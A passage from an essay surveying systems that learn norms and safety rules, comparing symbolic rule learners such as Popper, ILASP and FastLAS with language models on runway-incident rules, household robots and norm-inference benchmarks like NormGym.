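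They tested the system on two invented tasks. In one, it had to learn which shoes suit a business occasion. The other was a version of Zendo, a game with coloured pieces, in which the rules concern how the pieces relate to each other. Each dataset had 100 descriptions, with 10% of the training labels wrong. The two rival methods have the language model itself propose the rules. The ranges cover four language models, except the range for Iterative Hypothesis Refinement, which failed with one of them.

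| Method | Shoes | Zendo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 88% | 77–81% | 82–85% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95–98% | 47–60% | 71–79% |
| HypoGeniC | 52–83% | 47–73% | 63–72% |

The rival clearly won on shoes, where every rule lists properties of a single object. It did little better than chance on Zendo, even though it received the scenes as structured data instead of sentences. The advantage of a rule learner therefore appeared where relations matter, as they do in many norms. Each test set had only 20 items, and there were only three runs, so small differences mean little.

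Choosing the vocabulary was also much easier than it would be for norms. A program generated the descriptions by inserting attributes into sentence templates, so a typical text calls a shoe black, formal, expensive and made of leather. The Actor could find most of its predicates by listing the adjectives. By contrast, a nurse's report about a patient who gave in after long persuasion may contain neither "consent" nor "pressure". Yang and colleagues leave richer and more ambiguous text to future work.

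One of their sample rules classes expensive formal shoes as suitable, but the rule behind the data also required black leather. The learned rule is shorter and too permissive, like the FastLAS rule that left out sedation.

Some systems that use a language model still depend on a person to choose the predicates. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, have a language model translate short stories into facts and write ILASP's mode declarations, which people had written by hand in earlier work on the same stories. Whenever the system answers a question wrongly, ILASP learns from the correct answer. But the sample prompt lists the available predicates, `go_to` and `be_in`, so a person has already chosen them.

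In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) use no labelled cases. They give a language model a written description of a constraint and ask for the logical formula. This approach would suit a hospital that already has a code of conduct. The formulas often resembled those of human experts, though the results depended on how detailed the description was. Here too, people supplied the complete list of variables with their meanings, in order to test the translation separately from the choice of symbols.

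A language model can also narrow the search by suggesting the form of a rule. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILP-CoT, which works from a few labelled images or texts. A model that can process images picks out relevant features, writes facts about them and proposes some plausible rules. ILP-CoT keeps only the pattern of each rule and gives it to the rule learner Metagol as its language bias. If the model wrongly proposes that dogs are blue, the system keeps the pattern that something has some property, and Metagol may fill it in as "cats are yellow". If no rule fits, the system queries the model about each fact separately, then drops some predicates and tries new patterns, and finally starts again with other features.

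Peng and colleagues tested ILP-CoT on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The training pictures contain misleading regularities that the test pictures lack, such as large cubes always being grey. With a small model, Qwen-7B, ILP-CoT classified 82% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 52% for the model alone. NEUMANN, a specialised system with hand-written background knowledge and a vision network trained on similar pictures, reached 97%.

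Peng and colleagues then replaced Metagol with other rule learners. Popper's accuracy was 47%. ILASP did not finish within the five-minute limit per task, whereas Metagol usually took less than ten seconds. ILASP's timeout fits the earlier finding that it struggles because it lists every rule first. The timeout is not strong evidence about ILASP's limits, though, since five minutes is short and the rest of the system was designed around Metagol. They did not try FastLAS.

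Metagol is fast because its language bias is very tight, but this also means it cannot learn a norm with two nested exceptions if the model never proposes that norm's pattern. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that models may fail to propose the right structure for complicated rules. They also report that false facts become much more common as the number of subjects in an image grows, which suggests problems for norms that involve several people.

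For norms, the most promising part of this design may be the Critic. If the vocabulary for the letter-reading robot lacked a predicate for consent, a rule learner could not detect the gap, but a language model might well identify consent as relevant to reading somebody's post. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested this on moral cases. Choosing predicates is still a moral decision when a model does it, so somebody should review the list. Reading 200 predicates takes much less time than inventing them, although omissions are harder to spot than mistakes.

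### Runway safety rules from incident reports

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes the nearest test on real safety rules, in which a system learns which situations on an airport's runways are dangerous. Experts fixed the system's vocabulary, so it belongs with the first design, but it uses general-purpose models instead of a specially trained detector.

The dangerous cases come from 300 reports of incidents and crashes in a US aviation safety database. A language model reads each report, together with data on the airport's runways, and writes facts such as which aircraft was landing where. The harmless cases come from recorded movements of aircraft on ordinary days. The developers plot these movements on images of the airport and label the runways, and a model that can process images writes the facts from the images.

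The vocabulary has 13 entries. Three are versions of the conclusion that two aircraft are in a potential collision, and the other ten describe the situation. For example, an aircraft can be landing on a runway, taking off from it, crossing it or waiting on it, and two runways can be parallel or intersect.

Both models make mistakes, so most of the system consists of filters:

1. A program checks the facts from each report or image for consistency. The model gets three attempts, after which the system discards the item.
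2. The system pairs each report with an ordinary scene and runs Popper on the pair. If no rule separates the two, it discards the pair.
3. It combines the remaining pairs one at a time, starting with the oldest report, and runs Popper again after each addition. A new pair stays only if some set of rules still gets every accepted example right. Otherwise the system removes examples from the pair until the rest fit, or drops the pair. If it loses too many pairs this way, it starts again in random order.
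4. It deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many incidents as the rule with the widest coverage.

The result was 15 rules. One of them marks a potential collision when an aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing:

```
collision(A,B) :- landing_runway(B,R), cross_runway(A,R).
```

The test used 38 new scenarios, 28 of them real and 10 that the team constructed to represent typical dangers. Together they contained 44 dangerous and 44 harmless examples.

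| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| World2Rules | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o, writing rules from the reports | 70.4% |
| Popper, run once on all the extracted facts | 50.8% |

World2Rules found 39 of the 44 dangers and raised no false alarms. The single run of Popper also raised no false alarms, but its score corresponds to only 15 dangers found. Both used the same learner and vocabulary, so the difference comes from the filters. More reports also helped, as the F1 score was 52.5% with ten reports instead of 300.

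There were 300 reports, or 20 for each learned rule, before the filters removed some of the reports. This is much better evidence of generalisation than MedEthEx's four rules from four cases.

The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence of what language models can do today. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and current models are far more capable. It also received only the incident reports, without the ordinary traffic or a solver to check its rules. A fair comparison would use a recent model with access to both.

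The 94.0% score also measures only the rules, not the complete system. Wang and colleagues wrote the facts for the test scenarios by hand, so the rules had accurate descriptions. In use, a model would have to supply those facts from live data, and the test doesn't measure how many dangers the model would miss or falsely report.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of rules by hand to check that the vocabulary was adequate, and these rules classified every test example correctly. The comparison favours the hand-written rules, which were written to fit those scenarios. Still, experts can evidently write the rules themselves when there are ten predicates for describing a situation. Learning would be more useful in a domain with too many predicates and exceptions for that, but the team expects a much larger vocabulary to require further search techniques.

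World2Rules meets two of the six criteria for a realistic domain. Its rules relate aircraft to each other, and its training cases start as text and images. Its vocabulary and number of rules are well below the thresholds of 100 and 50, respectively, and the printed rules have no exceptions. The system also cannot represent time, so it can express that two aircraft are on the runway, but not that one must leave before the other reaches it.

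Two of the filters would be risky for norms. The third may discard a genuine exception as an extraction error because it contradicts the cases accepted before it. The fourth removes rules that cover few incidents. If the most common rule covered 60 reports, the filter would remove a rule that covered 11, even if those 11 were the worst accidents.

The learned rules also identify pairs of aircraft in danger without classing anyone's conduct as forbidden, so they are not norms. Wang and colleagues mention a 2023 near miss at New York's JFK airport, in which an aircraft crossed the wrong runway. Whether a crew may cross a runway depends on the controller's instructions, for which the vocabulary has no predicate. Someone would have to add one, and the front-end would then need radio traffic as well as aircraft positions.

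## Robots and assistants in the open world

The runway system has no predicate for a controller's instructions, but its developers know this and can add one before an airport relies on the rules. A household robot or a general-purpose assistant has to act in situations that its developers never considered. This motivates the sceptic's fourth premise, that such agents encounter morally relevant features nobody listed in advance.

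### What changes outside a closed setting

Learned rules contain variables, so they can apply to new objects. New kinds of object are a problem mainly because they tend to have new features. If a care home resident gets a hearing aid, the consent norm covers it as soon as the facts name its owner. But suppose the robot takes the hearing aid away overnight to charge it, with her consent, and she then can't hear the fire alarm. No rule can forbid this if the vocabulary has no predicate for devices that people depend on.

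Norms also differ between groups and change over time. Differences between groups are easy to represent if somebody has thought of them, since a predicate for the ward lets a rule apply on one ward and not on the next. Change is harder because old cases keep their old labels. Suppose a learner has 100 cases in which an act was acceptable, and the home then bans it. If every case counts equally and the facts don't record the date, a learner that minimises errors needs more than 100 new cases before it adopts the ban. ILED, the chatbot's learner, cannot repeal a ban because it never removes a rule.

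The robot must also decide quickly. Checking one proposed act against learned rules takes little computation, as the consent example showed, so most of the delay would come from planning and from describing the scene in predicates.

Finally, nobody labels the cases. A resident may shout at the robot, complain to a nurse the next day or say nothing. A learner that treats silence as approval will collect many false labels. One that ignores silence will have few examples of acceptable conduct, and without those the rule "everything is unethical" would fit all its data.

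### Three robots and their rules

Three experiments come closest to these conditions, although only one of them concerns norms.

| System | What it learned | What people supplied | Could new predicates appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership robot (2018) | Norms | Predicates, possible actions, corrections | No |
| NeSyC (2025) | Task rules | A few expert episodes | Possibly |
| Popper building towers (2026) | Task rules | Predicates, concepts to learn, language bias, labelled demonstrations | No |

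The oldest and most relevant paper is *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), in which Tan, Brawer and Scassellati taught a two-armed Baxter robot which objects it must not pick up, collect or throw away. If a user stops the robot from discarding an object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot records that it must not discard that object, that the user owns the object, and that it must not discard anything else the user owns. The robot can also infer a norm from examples of permitted and forbidden acts alone. It starts with a rule that forbids an act for every object, then adds conditions until the rule forbids few of the permitted cases.

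The robot is seldom certain who owns what, so it stores the probability that each person owns each object. When someone reprimands it, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot has learned not to discard owned objects, and gives Ann a 30% chance and Ben a 50% chance of owning a mug. If these are independent, the probability that somebody owns the mug is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When a person forbids the robot to discard the mug, Ann's probability rises to 0.3/0.65, about 46%, and Ben's to 0.5/0.65, about 77%. The reprimand could also mean that the robot's rules are wrong. The robot therefore revises its rules if they conflict with more than 10% of the permissions people have given, and otherwise only updates its estimates of ownership.

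Tan and colleagues tested the learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people who owned five blocks each. The three norms prohibited discarding any owned block, picking up the second person's blocks and collecting red blocks. When the system knew the owner and permissions for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. When it knew the permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 79%, and to 76% if ownership was also uncertain. A robot that assumed everything was permitted would have been right 58% of the time.

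In a further test, the system started without knowing any norms or who owned the blocks, and received a correction after each mistake. It made about six mistakes over 20 blocks, whether it was collecting or discarding them. A robot that learned nothing would have made about nine mistakes when collecting and 15 when discarding. The system learned quickly, but a family would still have to correct it on almost a third of the objects on the table.

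In the video demonstration, the robot refuses to discard an object because it belongs to the first user. A second user then claims to be the only owner, and the robot throws the object away. Most people would want to know whether the claim was true, but no learned rule could make the robot doubt a claim, because Tan and colleagues built the vocabulary from ownership and from properties a robot can easily perceive, such as colour and location. The system also cannot represent norms that involve time, such as those about borrowing.

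In a more recent system, a language model writes the facts and proposes the rules. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, describe an agent that revises its rules whenever an action fails:

1. A language model translates the robot's observations before and after each action into facts. Actions that worked become positive examples, and those that failed become negative ones.
2. The model proposes rules about when each action is possible and what it changes.
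3. The solver Clingo checks the rules against the examples. A set of rules scores the share of positive examples it covers minus the share of negative examples it covers, and examples from the current environment count for more.
4. The model revises its proposals in the light of the scores.
5. A planner uses the best rules until an action fails, and the failure then becomes a new example.

The extra weight in step 3 addresses the problem of changing norms, because recent cases can outvote a larger number of old ones.

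Choi and colleagues tested NeSyC with GPT-4o on four simulated benchmarks. In the hardest setting, even the conditions under which an action works could change during an episode. The table shows the share of tasks completed, first when nothing changed unexpectedly and then in the hardest setting.

| Benchmark | NeSyC | CLMASP, with fixed expert rules | AutoGen, a team of language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
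| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 83% → 71% | 89% → 24% | 59% → 31% |
| VirtualHome (household tasks) | 82% → 78% | 76% → 0% | 44% → 19% |
| Minecraft | 92% → 88% | 94% → 49% | 51% → 26% |
| RLBench (robot arm) | 86% → 79% | 95% → 0% | 43% → 22% |

The expert rules did best on three of the four benchmarks as long as nothing changed, but collapsed when something did. Symbolic rules are therefore brittle only if nobody revises them. The solver also mattered. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with a plain prompt to the language model, success in the hardest ALFWorld setting fell from 71% to 17%.

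NeSyC's rules describe what the robot is able to do, not what it is allowed to do, which makes its training much easier. If the robot fails to grip a drawer, the example can be labeled from that failure alone. But if a care robot takes Dave's insulin without asking, the action succeeds, and only another person's reaction can label it as wrong.

Reactions such as an angry "no" may also carry too little information. Choi and colleagues had a real robot arm tidy a desk under changing conditions. It completed 11% of the tasks when the language model judged only whether each action had worked, and 44% when the model also rewrote the observation to reflect the cause. It completed 56% with a person in the model's place, and 67% when people also supplied corrected examples. These percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably very few runs. Still, an angry "no" resembles a bare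 judgment of whether an action worked, and it may be the only feedback a household robot gets.

NeSyC could in principle add new predicates, since a language model writes the facts and the rules. The published analysis scores the rules on 39 predicates, such as whether an object can be grabbed or is switched on. This shows how well the system uses existing predicates, but not whether it can add one when a new feature matters.

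Popper needed more preparation in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026), where it learned to build towers of blocks in a simulated grid of nine squares. It first learned which material belongs at each level, then what counts as a tower, and finally where towers may stand. Each definition could use the earlier ones. The definition of a tower is recursive. A stack is a tower from a given level upwards if its first block suits that level and the remaining blocks form a tower from the next level.

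This rule let a system trained on towers of two and three blocks also build towers of four, with unfamiliar blocks and on squares that had been closed during training. The developers left out the necessary rule that wood belongs at the fourth level, then added it by hand to show that people can combine their own rules with learned ones. On average, the system needed 243 examples to get all three definitions exactly right, or 77 when the developers chose them carefully. Borys and Stepanova call the lack of autonomy the system's main limitation. They also warn that Popper may find no solution in a reasonable time if the background knowledge and language bias grow too large.

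None of these experiments shows a robot acquiring a morally relevant predicate by itself, so the fourth premise is true of existing systems. But it supports the sceptic's conclusion only if the vocabulary has to stay closed. A robot could ask people for missing features, as GenEth did, or have a language model draft new predicates. Someone would still have to notice the hearing-aid case first, and a rule learner cannot notice it from a description that omits the relevant feature.

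### Familiar norms and unfamiliar ones

A language model doesn't need a list of predicates, because its input can be any sentence or picture, including one about a hearing aid and a fire alarm. This gives it a clear advantage in the open world. But accepting open-ended input is different from learning an unfamiliar norm, and models do best on tests of norms they already know.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about knocking on doors, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat to the elderly. The models had to name the norm, decide whether someone had broken it and describe how others reacted. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, Intern-VL3 and LLaMA-4 Maverick averaged 95% on the stories and 84% on the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 99% and 93%. The hardest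 stories were the ones where a character punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violation. Text about queueing and littering is so common that these scores mostly reflect knowledge from training.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested models on household norms and reported much lower scores. In a typical scene, a person who is cooking asks for "the mug", and the model has to pick the clean one. The twelve models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and ten smaller ones from the Granite, Phi, Llama and Qwen families. They averaged 44%, and the best, GPT-4.1, reached 60%.

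People also disagreed about the answers, so these scores are less bad than they look. The 9,000 scenes derive from 51 questions that human participants had answered. People chose only the intended object in about half of their answers, and chose it along with other objects in another third. On the same 51 questions, eleven of the models scored between 39% and 69%. When Abrams and colleagues listed the norms in the prompt, the average rose to 71%, and GPT-4.1 got 99.6% right. The stronger models, then, mainly had trouble working out which norm applied, and could follow it once it was stated.

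*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the harder skill of working out an unknown norm. It places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with five to nine other agents, all subject to a norm that the newcomer doesn't know. The 50 norms, which cover, for example, which door to leave by, when to move, how a queue should bend and who may sit where, are deliberately arbitrary so that no model can have learned them in training. An agent can always break the norm, but a red X then appears on it for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to act on its final written statement of the norm, with no further learning. It succeeds if it completes its task without breaking the norm, and the shortest route always involves breaking it.

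| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, new layout | Task goals reached, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

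The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow the norm when it knew what the norm was, so most of its failures came from not having worked the norm out. Human participants reached 88% on a sample of 25 norms, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows only that people can solve the tasks.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without a penalty, but dropped the hypothesis only when it received a penalty itself.

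A rule learner avoids this kind of mistake. In Popper's terms, each unpunished move is a negative example, and the first one would have refuted the hypothesis. There was also plenty of data. An episode with six to ten agents and 200 steps contains 1,200 to 2,000 moves, each labelled by whether a red X appears. However, a rule learner would need predicates for distance and group membership before it could consider the right kind of norm. Li and colleagues compared the language models with people, planners and reinforcement learning, but not with a rule learner.

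Training a model for the task helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on norms outside its training set rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

Feedback about a norm is usually less clear than a red X. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer that breaks the norm is left without help. The newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, discusses exam questions with two GPT-5-nano agents, who share their reasoning only if its message follows a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". A memory of the last ten discussions was not enough to learn such norms, even with Claude Sonnet as the model. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model that studies the accepted messages and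 edits the newcomer's draft. The edited messages followed the norm 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. In some failures, the model had probably learned the norm but could not follow it, since norms that require using a word an exact number of times were among the hardest.

In the more revealing experiment, individual agents had habits that the group didn't enforce. The editing models copied these habits along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. In one case the norm required only a star symbol, but the learned description also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and choosing habits such as opening with a sonnet. The models kept copying, and Gemma 4 31B's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell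 by more than half.

The overlap step in FastLAS would help here. If each habit belongs to only one agent, the overlap between two agents' messages contains the star but none of the habits. Larger language models may be able to ignore the habits without such a step. When Li and colleagues gave every background agent an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms tested. However, they chose those eight because the model already solved them, so it may do worse on harder norms.

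Both tests understate how well a language model would do in an ordinary home, where many norms are familiar. They also cover only the models tested, and newer ones may do better. Still, they show that fluency with common norms is poor evidence that a model can learn local ones.

### Replace it, confine it or use it as a check

Chowdhury and colleagues favour replacing symbolic methods, which they argue work only in simplified environments and require people to encode each norm by hand. They envisage robots that use a language model to learn norms from past interactions. Learners such as FastLAS already reduce the hand-encoding by deriving rules from cases, though people usually still supply the vocabulary. A more serious objection to the language-model approach is that the best model in NormGym broke the local norm or failed its task in almost half of the episodes. Defenders of the approach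 can reply that the three strongest models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the weakness may shrink as models improve, and that no one has yet shown that rule learners can do better on the same test.

This reply does not help a care home that wants to inspect the norms its robot follows. The newcomers in NormGym write down what they think the norm is, and staff could read that. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of episodes even when it was given the true norm, so stating the norm correctly doesn't guarantee correct conduct.

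Others would limit rule learning to narrow domains with stable vocabularies. Borys and Stepanova aim at tasks that people can easily define by rules, such as sorting and assembly, and the same reasoning extends to regulated settings such as runways or drug dispensing. But learning may be unnecessary in such domains, since hand-written rules did better than learned ones on the runway test.

However, experts cannot always write the rules. They may be able to judge a case but not say what decides it, and the rules they do write can contain mistakes, as the file-sharing designer's did. Regulated domains also produce cases nobody foresaw, because their rules, like any others, contain open-textured words. But a hospital or an airport usually has somebody with the authority to decide such a case and amend the vocabulary afterwards, while few households have anyone willing to do that.

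On the third view, a neural agent performs the task and learned rules serve as a readable check on it. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a check can work, although its experiment tests reasoning about family relations, not norms. A language model reads a story and works out step by step how two characters are related. Popper has learned a table of how relations combine from earlier attempts, for example that a father's sister is an aunt. If the model concludes that a father's sister is a cousin, a program replaces "cousin" with "aunt" and discards all later steps, and the model continues from there.

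The table below gives the share of correct answers for the longest chains, which take eight to ten steps. In the middle column, the language model only extracts facts from the story, and a program does all the reasoning.

| Model | Model reasons alone | Program reasons | Model reasons, rules correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 19% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 14% | 42% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 19% | 33% | 42% |
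| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 70% | 75% |

The combination beat both alternatives for every model. On the shortest chains, the program that reasoned by itself did about as well for most models, but its errors in extracting facts accumulated as the stories grew longer. Chen and Ma compared Popper's rules with the true table and filled in whatever was missing, which nobody could do for the norms of a care home. The gains therefore show the value of having a correct table rather than of learning one.

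Norms create a further difficulty because a missing moral feature goes undetected. By contrast, Chen and Ma's program detects when a pair of relations is missing from the table and leaves the step alone. Rules without a predicate for dependence cannot distinguish taking the hearing aid from taking a torch to charge it, so the check lets both pass. The check also relies on facts from a neural network, so it will also be wrong if the network reports a smile as consent. The check is therefore least reliable in the situations that make the open world difficult.

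Supporters of symbolic rule learning can answer that a partial check still catches violations of the norms it covers, and that people can read and correct those norms. The rules could also go into the agent's instructions before it acts. Stating the norm greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results in NormGym and GPT-4.1's on the household scenes. But both tests stated the true norms, and an agent might follow a wrong rule just as faithfully.

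To catch unlisted features, the language model would have to compare each scene with its predicate description and report anything important that the description omits. A person could then decide whether to add a predicate. NormGym would allow a first test of this arrangement. A language model would propose the features, a rule learner would find the norm from the red crosses, and the newcomer would receive that rule instead of relying on its own guess.
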